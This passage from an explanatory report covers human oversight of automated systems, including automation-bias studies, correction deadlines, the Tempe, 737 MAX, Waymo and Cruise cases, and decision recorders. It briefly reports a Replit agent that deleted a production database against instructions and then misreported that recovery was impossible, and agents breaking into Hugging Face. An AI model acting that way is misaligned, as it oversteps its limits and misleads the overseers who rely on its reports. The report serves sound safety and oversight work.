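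The supervisor's first judgement may also become less independent with experience. In a pilot of the same experiment, participants estimated each price before seeing the model's prediction. Those with the visible two-factor model began to give estimates closer to its predictions, probably because they had learned the amounts it assigned to each bathroom and square foot. A dispatcher who has used a system for years might similarly reproduce its mistakes.

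Supervisors who decide before seeing the system's recommendation could reject more of its mistakes but also more of its correct recommendations. Physicians may have gained so little from GPT-4 partly because they held on to their first impressions and dismissed correct suggestions. Deciding first also uses up most of the time the system was supposed to save, so supervisors are likely to resist it unless the organisation limits it to a few types of decision.

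A warning about unusual cases takes much less effort. In the fourth apartment experiment, half of the 800 participants saw a red message above the two strange apartments that pointed out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates were further from the model's inflated prices, and seeing the model's workings no longer had a significant effect on their corrections. This result supports the idea that the numbers had distracted people from the rooms, and it is the best evidence here for any single remedy.

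But the researchers knew in advance which apartments would mislead the model. In practice, a second program would have to recognise unusual cases. It would miss some and flag many harmless ones, and supervisors soon learn to dismiss warnings that are usually false. Sánchez discusses a commercial model for detecting sepsis that made both kinds of error. When researchers tested it on more than 38,000 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false and it missed two thirds of the cases.

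An enforced pause gives the supervisor time to check but no guidance on what to look for. In the vehicle task, a shorter time limit made participants less accurate, but advising them to take their time did not help. In an emergency, a pause also delays every correct decision to catch a few wrong ones. A dispatch service could reserve pauses for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending its last available ambulance out of the area.

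Showing the evidence for and against each option gives the supervisor specific points to question, as the uncertainty information did in the study by Mercado and colleagues. However, a language model can write a plausible objection to almost anything. If the arguments against correct recommendations are as persuasive as those against wrong ones, supervisors will reject more of both. An ambiguous item can also backfire, as it did in the convoy experiments. The display should therefore list only points the supervisor can check, such as "road reported closed at 14:05".

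General training about AI differs from practice on a particular system's failures. The 44 physicians had 20 hours of training about AI. A dispatcher could instead work through 30 past calls that her own system got wrong, mixed with calls it got right so that she doesn't learn to reject everything. The practice should also include some cases without the system. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months after AI arrived in their clinics, they found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, compared with 28.4% in the three months before. Differences in the patients or the season may explain some of the drop, but it is still a reason to keep practicing without AI.

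When real mistakes are rare, planted errors give supervisors more to catch. Airports use a version of this when they insert images of weapons into X-rays of passengers' luggage to test staff. Suppose a dispatch system errs once in 1,000 recommendations and a supervisor reviews 100 per shift, so she meets a real mistake about once in ten shifts. With two planted errors per shift, she would see about 21 mistakes over ten shifts instead of one, and would learn the result of each test immediately. The organisation could also measure how often she catches planted errors. If she correctly rejected 72% of 200, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. Collecting that much evidence from real mistakes would take years.

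The software has to withdraw any error planted to test supervisors before someone acts on it, or the test could send an ambulance to the wrong address. The planted errors must also resemble the system's real ones, because supervisors who practise on obvious mistakes may still overlook subtle ones. Staff may see the tests as a trap, especially if managers use the scores for discipline. And if supervisors suspect a test whenever they see something strange, they may be slower to act on a real emergency.

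### Holding the supervisor accountable

As another safeguard, Dratsch suggests making sure users feel accountable for their own decisions. His experiment did not test this, but psychologists had been studying the idea in aviation since the 1990s. Their results are mixed and depend on whether an experimenter imposes the accountability or the supervisor feels it.

The least favourable result comes from professional pilots. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested them in simulated flights with automated aids that sometimes missed an event or gave a wrong cue. Telling pilots that they would have to account for themselves made no significant difference to their performance. But when the researchers analysed the results afterwards, they found that pilots who felt accountable for their performance and for how they used the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors.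 *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports the same association among students who felt accountable for how they worked with the automation.

Such an association doesn't prove that feeling accountable causes people to check, because careful pilots may both check more and feel more responsible. Professional pilots may also feel accountable already, since their licences and lives depend on their decisions. If so, an experimenter's instruction would add little.

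Later work is more favourable to imposed accountability. Wilkins's thesis, *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, cites a 2000 study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick as evidence that accountability can improve performance. In the thesis experiment, 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task with an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more errors, but not in the accountable group. The participants were again students, and Wilkins notes that most research on accountability concerns how people deal with each other, so its lessons may not carry over to automation.

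How much a supervisor checks probably also depends on what she is accountable for. If she answers only for bad outcomes, she can protect herself by rejecting advice whenever a mistake would be embarrassing, or by following the system so that she can blame it. The pilots and students who checked more felt responsible for how they used the automation. An organisation could encourage this sense of responsibility by asking supervisors, in a small sample of decisions, to give a reason for accepting or rejecting the advice other than that the system recommended it. At 20 seconds each, five reasons would take less than two minutes per shift. Giving a reason for every decision would take over half an hour per 100 decisions, and supervisors would soon resort to stock phrases.

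A supervisor's later account of what she checked may be inaccurate even if she is honest. When Mosier and colleagues asked pilots to describe their decisions, the pilots were likely to "remember" cues they had expected to see but that never appeared.

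## From noticing a mistake to correcting it in time

A supervisor who notices a mistake may still be too late to correct it. She has to notice it, understand it, decide what to do and act, and all four steps must fit into the time before harm becomes unavoidable:

t(notice) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(act) < T

Here T is the time from when the mistake becomes visible to the last moment a correction would still work. That deadline comes before the harm because the correction takes time. A car has to brake, and an ambulance on the wrong road has to turn round.

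Suppose dispatch software sends an ambulance towards a closed bridge, and the crew will pass the last useful junction in 240 seconds. On average, the dispatcher takes 90 seconds to notice the mistake, 60 to understand it, 30 to decide what to do and 45 to reach the crew by radio. The total is 225 seconds, so the average correction arrives in time. But if the total varies with a standard deviation of 60 seconds, about four in ten corrections come too late. An organisation should therefore test whether corrections arrive in time in slow cases too. A better display may shorten the first two steps, but it won't reduce delays caused by a busy radio channel.

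### What an override needs

Even a fast supervisor needs authority to override the system, a control that works and a safe state to fall back on.

A supervisor has authority if she may act without asking anyone and the system must carry out her commands. Some supervisors have much less authority. Waymo's remote staff, for example, respond to queries from its robotaxis, but according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), they only give advice, which the car's software can use or reject.

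The control a person uses to take over from the system has to work under emergency conditions, not just in a demonstration. In Uber's test cars, the safety driver could take over at once by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. In one of the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots' last means of control was a wheel they could not turn at the speed they were flying.

Which state is safe depends on the system and its surroundings. A train can usually stop safely, but an aircraft in flight can't. The EU's AI Act calls for a stop button or something similar on high-risk systems, but stopping can also endanger people, as when a car stops in front of a fire engine and delays help to those waiting for it.

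### The Tempe crash, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving the car, a modified Volvo, at about 44 mph. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The times below come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

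| Seconds before impact | What the software registered or did | What the safety driver did |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | | Looked down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg as a vehicle outside the car's path | |
| 5.2 | Lidar, a laser scanner, detected an unknown, stationary object | |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Classification switched between "vehicle" and "other" | |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | |
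| 1.5 | Unknown object partly in the path; planned to steer round it | |
| 1.2 | Bicycle fully in the path; detected an emergency and suppressed braking for one second | |
| About 1 | | Looked up |
| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | |
| 0.02 | | Turned the steering wheel |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not determine that she was walking across the road. Its designers had also not accounted for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber trained its safety drivers to expect them.

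Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. It relied on the safety driver to recognise a real emergency and take over, but the software gave her no alert when the delay began. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if it could prevent the collision within its braking limit of 0.71 g, about three quarters of what the car could achieve on that road. It could not prevent this collision within that limit, and the designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to soften the impact.

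The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver could have seen Herzberg 3.9 seconds before impact, as the car came out of a curve, and stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. That deadline, about two seconds before impact, seems to leave some margin, because a car braking at 0.92 g from 44 mph stops in about 70 feet, a distance it would otherwise cover in 1.1 seconds. By either estimate, the safety driver looked up too late to react and stop the car.

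### Would more transparency have saved her?

The tablet in the car showed the route and the car's movement, but not how the software had classified the objects around the car. A fuller display would probably not have helped, because the safety driver was streaming a video on her phone and would have missed it. An attentive driver would have done better to watch the road, where she could see a woman with a bicycle, than to watch a tablet where the software's label for the woman kept changing.

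An audible alert can reach a driver who is looking elsewhere, but it has to sound early enough for the driver to act. About 19 minutes before the crash, an alert sounded as the system was disengaging, and the same driver took control three seconds later. If she had needed three seconds again, an alert would have needed to sound five seconds before impact to meet the NTSB's deadline. The radar had first detected Herzberg only 0.6 seconds before that, and the software placed her outside the car's path. A system that sounded an alert on so little evidence would do so constantly, and its drivers would soon ignore it.

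Automatic braking looks more promising. Volvo had fitted the car with collision warning and emergency braking, but Uber disabled both while its own software was driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact and the brakes would have engaged at 1.4 seconds. Even if the driver did nothing, the simulated car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed ideal sensors and a steady walking pace, but Thatcham Research, a British research centre, got similar results on a test track with a dummy.

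Uber could have learned more by watching the person supervising its car than she could by watching the software. While the car was moving on public roads, she looked down 34% of the time, once for 26.5 seconds on the stretch of road where the crash later happened. A camera recorded this, but Uber's managers rarely reviewed such videos. Five months before the crash, Uber had also cut its crews from two people per car to one. After the crash, it put a second person back and installed a camera system that alerts the driver and reports to a manager when the driver looks away for several seconds.

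Uber also changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and gradually removed the delay before braking. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told investigators that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If Uber's own estimate is right, these changes would have gained more time than any plausible change to the display.

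### A function the pilots did not know about

In the Boeing 737 MAX accidents, the pilots supervising the automation were watching closely. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. On both aircraft, a faulty sensor reading indicated that the nose was too high. A function called MCAS, which is conventional software rather than AI, responded by repeatedly adjusting the tail to push the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, so the Lion Air crew had no reason to suspect it.

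Official investigations showed that the assumptions about timing were unrealistic. According to the US House transportation committee's final report in 2020, federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond to such a fault within four seconds. In 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and judged the outcome catastrophic. A 2019 NTSB report found that Boeing had tested pilots' responses to the tail's movement alone, without the other alerts the faulty sensor would set off. In the real cockpit, the captain's control column shook to warn of a stall, and other alerts indicated that the airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. These alerts were accurate about the instruments but did not show what was moving the tail.

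The Lion Air captain raised the nose more than 20 times, and each time MCAS pushed it back down. The day before, another crew had met the same fault on the same aircraft. They didn't know about MCAS either, but they switched off the electric motor that adjusts the tail and landed safely. A supervisor can therefore sometimes correct a system without understanding it, if she recognises that a standard procedure applies. But the earlier crew had a third pilot in the cockpit to help, and the next day's crew did not find the same solution.

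By the time of the Ethiopian accident, the US regulator had told airlines which procedure to use, and the pilots switched off the motor that adjusts the tail. But the aircraft was by then flying too fast for them to turn the manual wheel that does the same job. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Telling pilots about MCAS would have shortened the time they needed to understand the fault, but the Ethiopian pilots also needed a manual control that they could use at that speed.

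### One supervisor, many systems

The safety driver in Tempe had one car to watch. When one person serves many systems, each mistake also has to wait its turn, and the waiting time counts against the same deadline. The minimum number of supervisors is

requests per minute × minutes per request

If ten requests arrive each minute and each takes half a minute to handle, they occupy five supervisors full-time. In practice, five are too few, because requests arrive in bunches and the queue never clears. If requests arrive at random, standard queueing formulas give an average wait of about 18 seconds with six supervisors and less than 2 seconds with eight.

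An emergency can increase both the number of requests and the time each one takes. If requests rise to 40 a minute and each takes a minute, the service needs 40 supervisors. The eight on duty can clear only eight requests a minute, so the backlog grows by 32 a minute. After ten minutes, 320 requests are waiting, and the newest will wait 40 minutes. Clear explanations help only if they reduce the time per request, and even if they halved it, the service would still need 20 supervisors.

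Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. If each request takes 30 seconds, the agents can handle at most 140 a minute, or one per car every 21 minutes. Nobody outside the company can check how close the actual number of requests comes to that limit. None of the seven companies that answered US Senator Ed Markey's questions about their remote staff disclosed how often those staff intervene, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

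### San Francisco's power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go, and they stay put until someone answers. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when its fleet was smaller. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

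Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that 829 of its cars drove in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. Requests for help rose far above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 p.m. If each of the 829 cars had asked for help every three minutes, and each request had taken 30 seconds, Waymo would have needed about 138 agents for San Francisco alone. That rate is invented, but it shows that when many cars need help for the same reason, they can quickly overwhelm a service that copes well with isolated problems.

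The cars made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo points out that some of these had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that the car drove on by itself after more than 96% of the stops. After the rest, someone had to fetch the car. The county transportation authority, SFCTA, counts at least 63 such retrievals.

The most serious consequences appear in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's emergency services. An ambulance dispatched at 5.14 p.m. met a disabled Waymo car on the way. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5.28 and again at 5.55, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. The hotline was supposed to be the remedy when a car got stuck, but city dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than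 two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold. The longest call lasted 53 minutes.

The two accounts do not fully agree. Waymo reports no notable problems at dark signals before about 5 p.m., but firefighters who reached the burning substation at 2.20 p.m. found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it. The city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. SFMTA acknowledges that its records are incomplete and that it can't always separate the effects of the cars from those of the power cut.

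Even a remote agent who understood every request perfectly might not have prevented this. Hundreds of requests had a single cause, so the missing information was about the fleet as a whole. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune (2025) and saw no apparent software failure in the cars themselves. Some robotaxis also blocked one another. Stanford CIS, a centre at Stanford's law school, points out that clearing such a jam may mean moving particular cars first, which is difficult if remote staff treat each car separately.

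### Ways to gain time

An earlier warning gives the supervisor more time to act. Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic signals suddenly increase, so that managers can respond before a backlog builds. This alert can be reliable because it draws on many cars. A warning about a single object, as in Tempe, is less accurate the earlier it sounds, because there is weaker evidence behind it.

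Requiring approval before a system acts removes the rush to stop a bad decision. It suits rare actions that can wait, such as shutting down a hospital's power supply for maintenance. Where delay does harm, the designer has to decide what happens if nobody answers. Waymo's cars waited at the junction, but a better default might be to pull over after a minute, if there is room. Waymo can now mark an area as blacked out, which reduces the number of requests its cars make.

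When a step is reversible, a mistake can still be corrected after the step is taken. A dispatcher can send an ambulance towards an incident at once and confirm the exact address while it is on the way. The supervisor also needs to know that the step is reversible. *When Should a Human Take Back Control?* (Yan, Roze and colleagues, 2026) recounts how, in July 2025, an AI coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database despite repeated instructions restricting changes, then wrongly reported that recovery was impossible. A supervisor who believed the report might have given up on data she could have restored. Some actions, such as giving a drug, can't be undone, though a doctor can sometimes give a small dose first.

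Automatic stopping is the only option when the time available, T, is shorter than a person's reaction time. Volvo's automatic brakes would have engaged 1.4 seconds before impact, which is too little time for most drivers to brake themselves. But Boeing's MCAS was also an automatic safety function, and it acted on one faulty sensor. The redesigned version compares two sensors and limits how often and how strongly MCAS can act. An automatic stop needs similar protection against false readings, and its designers must check that stopping is safe for everyone nearby.

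Finally, an organisation can set rules for when a person takes over and when the system resumes. Uber's cars sounded an early alert before they left the mapped area and began to slow down if the driver did not respond. This works when the system can predict its own limits. Yan and colleagues propose a rule for AI agents whose mistakes come in clusters, because one error misleads the next step. In their model, each mistake raises the expected rate of further mistakes, and the effect then fades:

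expected rate = baseline + sum of the fading effects of past mistakes

Suppose the baseline rate is 0.1 mistakes an hour, and each mistake raises that rate by 0.5, an increase that halves every hour. Immediately after a mistake, the expected rate is 0.6. If the organisation returns control to the agent once the rate falls below 0.3, a person stays in charge for about 80 minutes. The model also includes a penalty for each handover, so that control does not keep switching back and forth.

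There is some evidence that mistakes cluster. In records of coding agents and of other multi-step tasks, models that took past mistakes into account predicted later ones better than models that did not. Yan and colleagues call these analyses exploratory, and they tested the takeover rule only in simulations, where it did better than leaving either the person or the AI permanently in charge. The rule also assumes that the supervisor sees each mistake as soon as it happens, which is a large assumption given how often people accept wrong advice that they could have checked. A missed mistake would leave the agent in control when it was most likely to err again.

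### When the override is the mistake

A person who steps in can also turn a correct decision into a wrong one. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing. According to the preliminary account in the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car prompted a remote agent to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

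All seven companies in Senator Markey's inquiry claimed that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office thinks the Austin case casts doubt on this. The claim is hard to defend for the questions that matter, because a car that requests help when its software is uncertain has little basis for rejecting the answer.

As a system improves, mistaken overrides become more important relative to the mistakes its supervisor corrects. Suppose a system errs once in 100 decisions, and its supervisor corrects 80% of the mistakes but also overrides 2% of the correct decisions. In 10,000 decisions, she corrects 80 mistakes and makes 198 new ones. Her work does more good than harm only if one of the system's mistakes is more than about 2.5 times as harmful as one of hers. If the system errs once in 1,000 decisions and her rates stay the same, that ratio rises to about 25.

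One remedy is to make it easier to stop a system than to let it proceed. In Austin, the wrong "No" sent the car past children boarding a bus, when a wrong "Yes" would only have kept it waiting a little longer. Waymo could require a second agent to confirm any answer that lets a car pass a possible school bus. But applying the same rule to every dark traffic light in a power cut would double the number of agents needed and leave more cars blocking ambulances.

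## Records that let a decision be reconstructed and the system repaired

The remote agent in Austin who answered "No" about a school bus may have misread a clear image, or the red lights may not have been visible in it. Nobody can tell which without knowing what was on the agent's screen at that moment. A live display doesn't preserve that information, because each new image replaces the last.

Investigators can't always reconstruct what the supervisor's screen showed from the system's other data. An update may have changed the layout, and a regenerated explanation may differ from the original. The supervisor's memory is unreliable too, since some pilots in the experiments on automation bias reported remembering cues that never appeared. If an AI agent works for hours on its own, there may be no witness. Foster (2026) points out in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*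 that people may notice a problem long after the decisions that led to it.

### What a decision record contains

A decision record is the stored material from which others can reconstruct a decision. It needs seven things.

| What to store | What investigators can't tell without it |
|---|---|
| Inputs, including sensor failures | Whether the system had false or missing information |
| Model version and settings | Which software to test |
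| Outputs and any stated reasons | What the system decided, and on what grounds |
| The screen as displayed | What the supervisor could have known |
| The supervisor's actions | What she opened, accepted or changed |
| Synchronised times | What came first |
| Protection against alteration | Whether the record is still the original |

An empty field in the inputs could mean that there was nothing to measure or that the sensor had failed. Rules published on EUR-Lex for event data recorders, which store data from the seconds around a car crash, therefore require the recorder to note when a sensor has failed.

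Recording the screen takes relatively little storage. One image per second, at 200 kilobytes each, comes to under 6 gigabytes for an eight-hour shift.

Protection against alteration often starts with a checksum, a short code that software computes from a record's contents. If the record changes, the checksum almost certainly no longer matches. Checksums reveal accidental damage but not forgery, since a forger can compute a new one. A stronger method stores a cryptographic code for each record in the next record and regularly sends the latest code to an outside body. Anyone who altered an old record would then have to alter every later one too, and the result would still not match the code the outside body holds.

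### The drone that skipped a cell

In *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation*, Winfield, Webb and colleagues (2024) staged a mock accident with a volunteer in a wearable robotic frame. Other volunteers investigated what had happened, why, and how to prevent it from happening again. They interviewed the wearer and the witnesses and compared their testimony with the robot's log.

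The same questions apply to an invented case. A drone searches a hillside for a missing hiker. Its software divides the area into 36 cells, plans a route and removes cells where the hiker is unlikely to be. A supervisor follows the search on a map. The drone skips cell 14, and the next morning a ground team finds the hiker there, alive but dangerously cold.

The investigators start by building a timeline. According to the drone's log, the software dropped cell 14 at 14:12:08. According to the control station's log, the supervisor pressed "Continue" at 14:11:20, so she seems to have pressed it before the software dropped the cell. But a radio message in both logs shows that the drone's clock was 95 seconds fast, so the software had dropped the cell 47 seconds before she pressed the button.

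| Corrected time | Event |
|---|---|
| 14:10:31 | Terrain model labels cell 14 "water" |
| 14:10:33 | Software drops cell 14 from the route |
| 14:10:35 | Screen displays "Route updated" |
| 14:11:20 | Supervisor presses "Continue" |
| 14:31:10 | Flight ends; map shows all 36 cells in green |
| 14:31:50 | Supervisor marks the area as searched |
| 09:20 next day | Ground team finds the hiker in cell 14 |

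By then the decision was 19 hours old. Recorders usually save space by writing over their oldest data. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) reports that aircraft recorders typically hold 17 to 25 hours of data, and that car recorders sometimes hold only 30 seconds. If the drone had kept recording overnight with 17 hours of storage, it would have erased the record of the decision before anyone knew it mattered. The rescue service should therefore copy the log after every flight.

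Next, the investigators load the recorded inputs into an offline copy of the same software. When the copy reproduces the decision, they change one input at a time to find what caused it. The ambulance service used the same method to test its triage system's explanations.

| Input changed | Cell 14 skipped in how many of 20 runs |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Battery at 90% instead of 41% | 20 |
| Wind at 2 metres per second instead of 9 | 20 |
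| Terrain "marsh" instead of "water" | 0 |

The wrong terrain label changed the decision, so the investigators look for its source. They trace it to the terrain model. The drone's thermal camera was reading 3°C too low, but when they correct the temperatures and run the model again, it still labels the cell "water". It also labels 11 of 40 other images of marshes "water". The camera still needs recalibrating, though it didn't cause this error.

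The stored screens show a second fault. The map used green for every cell that needed no more flying, whether the drone had searched it or skipped it, and the message "Route updated" did not mention cell 14. To judge the supervisor fairly, the investigators show these screens to eight of her colleagues without telling them how the search ended, and all eight mark the area as searched. The service's procedure was also at fault, because it let a supervisor close an area without seeing a list of skipped cells.

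If the service repaired only the model, the next skipped cell would be just as hard to notice, whatever the reason for skipping it. Even with the record, nobody can know whether the drone's camera would have found the hiker, because the drone never flew over cell 14.

### Repairing the system and looking back

The service retrains the terrain model with more images of marshes, colours skipped cells red, and requires supervisors to review each one before they close an area. It then replays the original flight to check that the drone would now search cell 14.

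One corrected case proves little, so the service also goes through 200 past searches, in which the old model had skipped 310 cells because it classified them as water. Staff check the images and find that 262 were water and 48 were wet ground. The new model still skips 259 of the 262, but only 6 of the 48. Engineers must not use these 48 cells for retraining, or the model could pass the test by memorising them. They also have to run the new model on cells the old one didn't skip, in case it now skips some of those.

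If ground teams later covered 41 of the 48 cells, a person who is still missing could be in one of the seven left unsearched. The review may therefore lead to a new search as well as better software, and the search is more urgent.

### When a replay fails

A replay is hardest to interpret when the same inputs can give different outputs, as they often do with language models. If a system makes a certain mistake in 5% of runs, there is about a 36% chance (0.95²⁰) that the mistake won't appear in any of 20 replays, and investigators need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. If the original inputs produce the mistake in 3 of 20 runs and the altered inputs in none, the difference could easily be chance. It helps to record the random seed, the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, although different hardware can still change the output.

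Investigators may be unable to rerun a decision if the supplier has since replaced the model. Many organisations use models that run on a supplier's computers, and a new version with the same name may make different decisions. An emergency service needs its own copy of the model, or a contract that obliges the supplier to keep old versions for as long as an inquiry might need them. Otherwise, investigators can look for patterns in recorded decisions, but they can't change one input and see whether the decision changes.

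A replay also becomes less realistic after the first changed decision. If the drone had searched cell 14, it would have reached the next cell later, with less battery and different images. The investigators would need to simulate the rest of the flight, and the simulation could be wrong too.

Decisions are even harder to reconstruct when several AI agents work together. Foster argues that a failure may result from many decisions by different agents that each looked reasonable. Investigators may then be able to establish only a partial order of events. They know that one agent sent a message before another received it, but not which of two unconnected steps came first. According to Foster, automatic methods for finding the responsible agent and the decisive mistake remain unreliable, even with leading models.

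The agents' written reasoning can help fill such gaps. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an inquiry into how OpenAI's agents came to break into the AI company Hugging Face, used recorded reasoning as evidence. Since written reasoning does not always reflect how an agent reached its decision, investigators should treat a stated reason as a lead and test it where they can.

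### The ethical black box

Winfield and Jirotka (2017), in *The case for an ethical black box*, proposed that robots and autonomous systems should carry a recorder like an aircraft's flight data recorder. They considered it essential to finding out why a robot caused an accident and who is accountable. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) adds that the recorder should capture the robot's internal states, so that an investigator can follow its reasoning in the moments before an accident. The paper leaves open which data to record, how often, over what period, and how to protect people's privacy.

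In a later draft standard, *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022) answer some of these questions for robots that interact directly with people. The standard specifies time-stamped records with checksums and a separate field for the robot's own clock. That field would have exposed the drone's 95-second error. The recorder must also store the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, so that recording can't disturb the robot's behaviour. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that a robot would break this rule if it consulted its own black box to answer "Why did you just do that?"

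The draft requires less than investigators need. The fields for sensor readings, movements, decisions and reasons are all optional, so a recorder could meet the standard without storing any decisions. The draft has no dedicated field for a supervisor's screen, although manufacturers can add their own fields. Its checksum is not cryptographic, so it offers little protection against forgery. The *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) describes a black box that also records what the human operator did, what effects followed and where.

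### Grading transparency for investigators

The IEEE has since ratified its draft transparency standard, as *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (2023) notes, and published it as IEEE 7001-2021. The standard grades a system separately for each of five audiences, from 0 (no transparency) to 5. Winfield and colleagues summarise how the draft's levels for accident investigators apply to robots. Each level from 3 upwards includes the one before it.

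| Level | What investigators get |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during the accident |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A log in a standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools for visualising the log |

In the drone case, a level 3 log would contain the decision to drop cell 14, and a level 4 log would add the reason, "water". But no level in this summary covers the supervisor's screen, so the fault in the map might have gone undiscovered even with a level 5 drone.

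The levels for end users cover quite different things. They start with a manual and rise to a robot that can answer "What would you do if...?" A high grade for users therefore doesn't imply a useful log. A system complies with the standard if it reaches level 1 for just one audience, which a manual might achieve, so Winfield and colleagues warn that simply calling a system compliant is misleading. A buyer should specify a level for each audience.

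Not every robot needs the highest level. In one of the paper's examples, a hospital cleaning robot needs only level 3 for investigators because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Recorded reasons matter much more for a search drone with a learned terrain model.

The drafters also debated whether a system should provide a plain log or an interpretation of it. An interpretation is easier to follow, but it may contain new errors because the system generates it. An inquiry should have the plain log even if it also gets an interpretation.

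### Recorders for automated driving

Cars with automated driving need a different recorder from ordinary cars because investigators have to establish whether the software or a person was driving. This recorder is called a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). *IWG on EDRs/DSSAD* (Doherty, 2021) quotes the aim of a United Nations working group on these recorders, which is to establish the cause of a crash and the status of both the automated system and the driver.

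According to UN News (2026), new global rules require such a system in automated vehicles, with safety-relevant data available for oversight. One of the two legal texts behind these rules, draft Regulation 185, is not yet final. The United Nations (2026) sent it to the countries in its vehicle agreement on 30 July 2026, and it will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

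GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that the working group has agreed to make images a mandatory part of the record. The amount of time recorded matters as much as the type of data. A recording of the last 7 seconds before the Tempe crash, for example, would have covered everything from when the radar first detected Elaine Herzberg, 5.6 seconds before impact. But it would not have shown that the safety driver had been looking down for a third of the trip, which investigators needed to know to see that Uber's supervision had failed.

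Car-parts suppliers want to limit these requirements. In *Automated driving moves closer to deployment as UN adopts global safety framework* (2026), their European association, CLEPA, warns that storing non-essential data would raise costs and complicate vehicles. This is a reasonable objection to keeping all data forever, but a weaker one to keeping detailed records for a few days and saving them permanently only after an incident. However, such a short period would mean losing the records of mistakes that are discovered later.

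### The Cruise collision

A complete recording does little for accountability if the regulator receives only an incomplete summary. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. According to the American Association for Justice's *NHTSA, automated driving systems manufacturer Cruise agree to consent order* (2024), the car braked but hit her, and she fell underneath. It stopped, then moved again, dragging her about 20 feet.

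Cruise had to report the crash to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, within one day and again within ten. Neither report mentioned the dragging, according to the Products Liability Law Reporter, although Cruise disclosed it in an updated report the following month. NHTSA says it discovered the omission by watching video it had requested from the company. Cruise maintained that it had carried out a reasonable review in good faith.

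The missing detail was also the most important one for repairing the system. Another driver had started the accident, and the car could not stop in time to avoid the pedestrian. But moving off with the pedestrian underneath was the car's own mistake, which engineers could work on. A month after the crash, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software, as ABC7 News' *NHTSA* (2024) reports. California had already suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation.

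In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty and submit a plan to improve its reporting. For at least two years, it also had to tell NHTSA how many cars it was running and how far they drove, summarise relevant software updates, and report traffic violations. The reporting problem went beyond one accident, as Cruise also amended four other crash reports.

A written report contains only what its author selects, and a regulator may not know what else to ask for. After a serious crash, a company should therefore have to hand over the original recording with its report. The recording also has to be long enough to cover the whole incident. According to Engadget's *GM’s Cruise fined $1.5 million for omitting details*, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian at around 7 mph. At that speed, the 20-foot drag lasted about two seconds, and a recording that ended when the car first stopped would have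 missed it.

### Objections to keeping records

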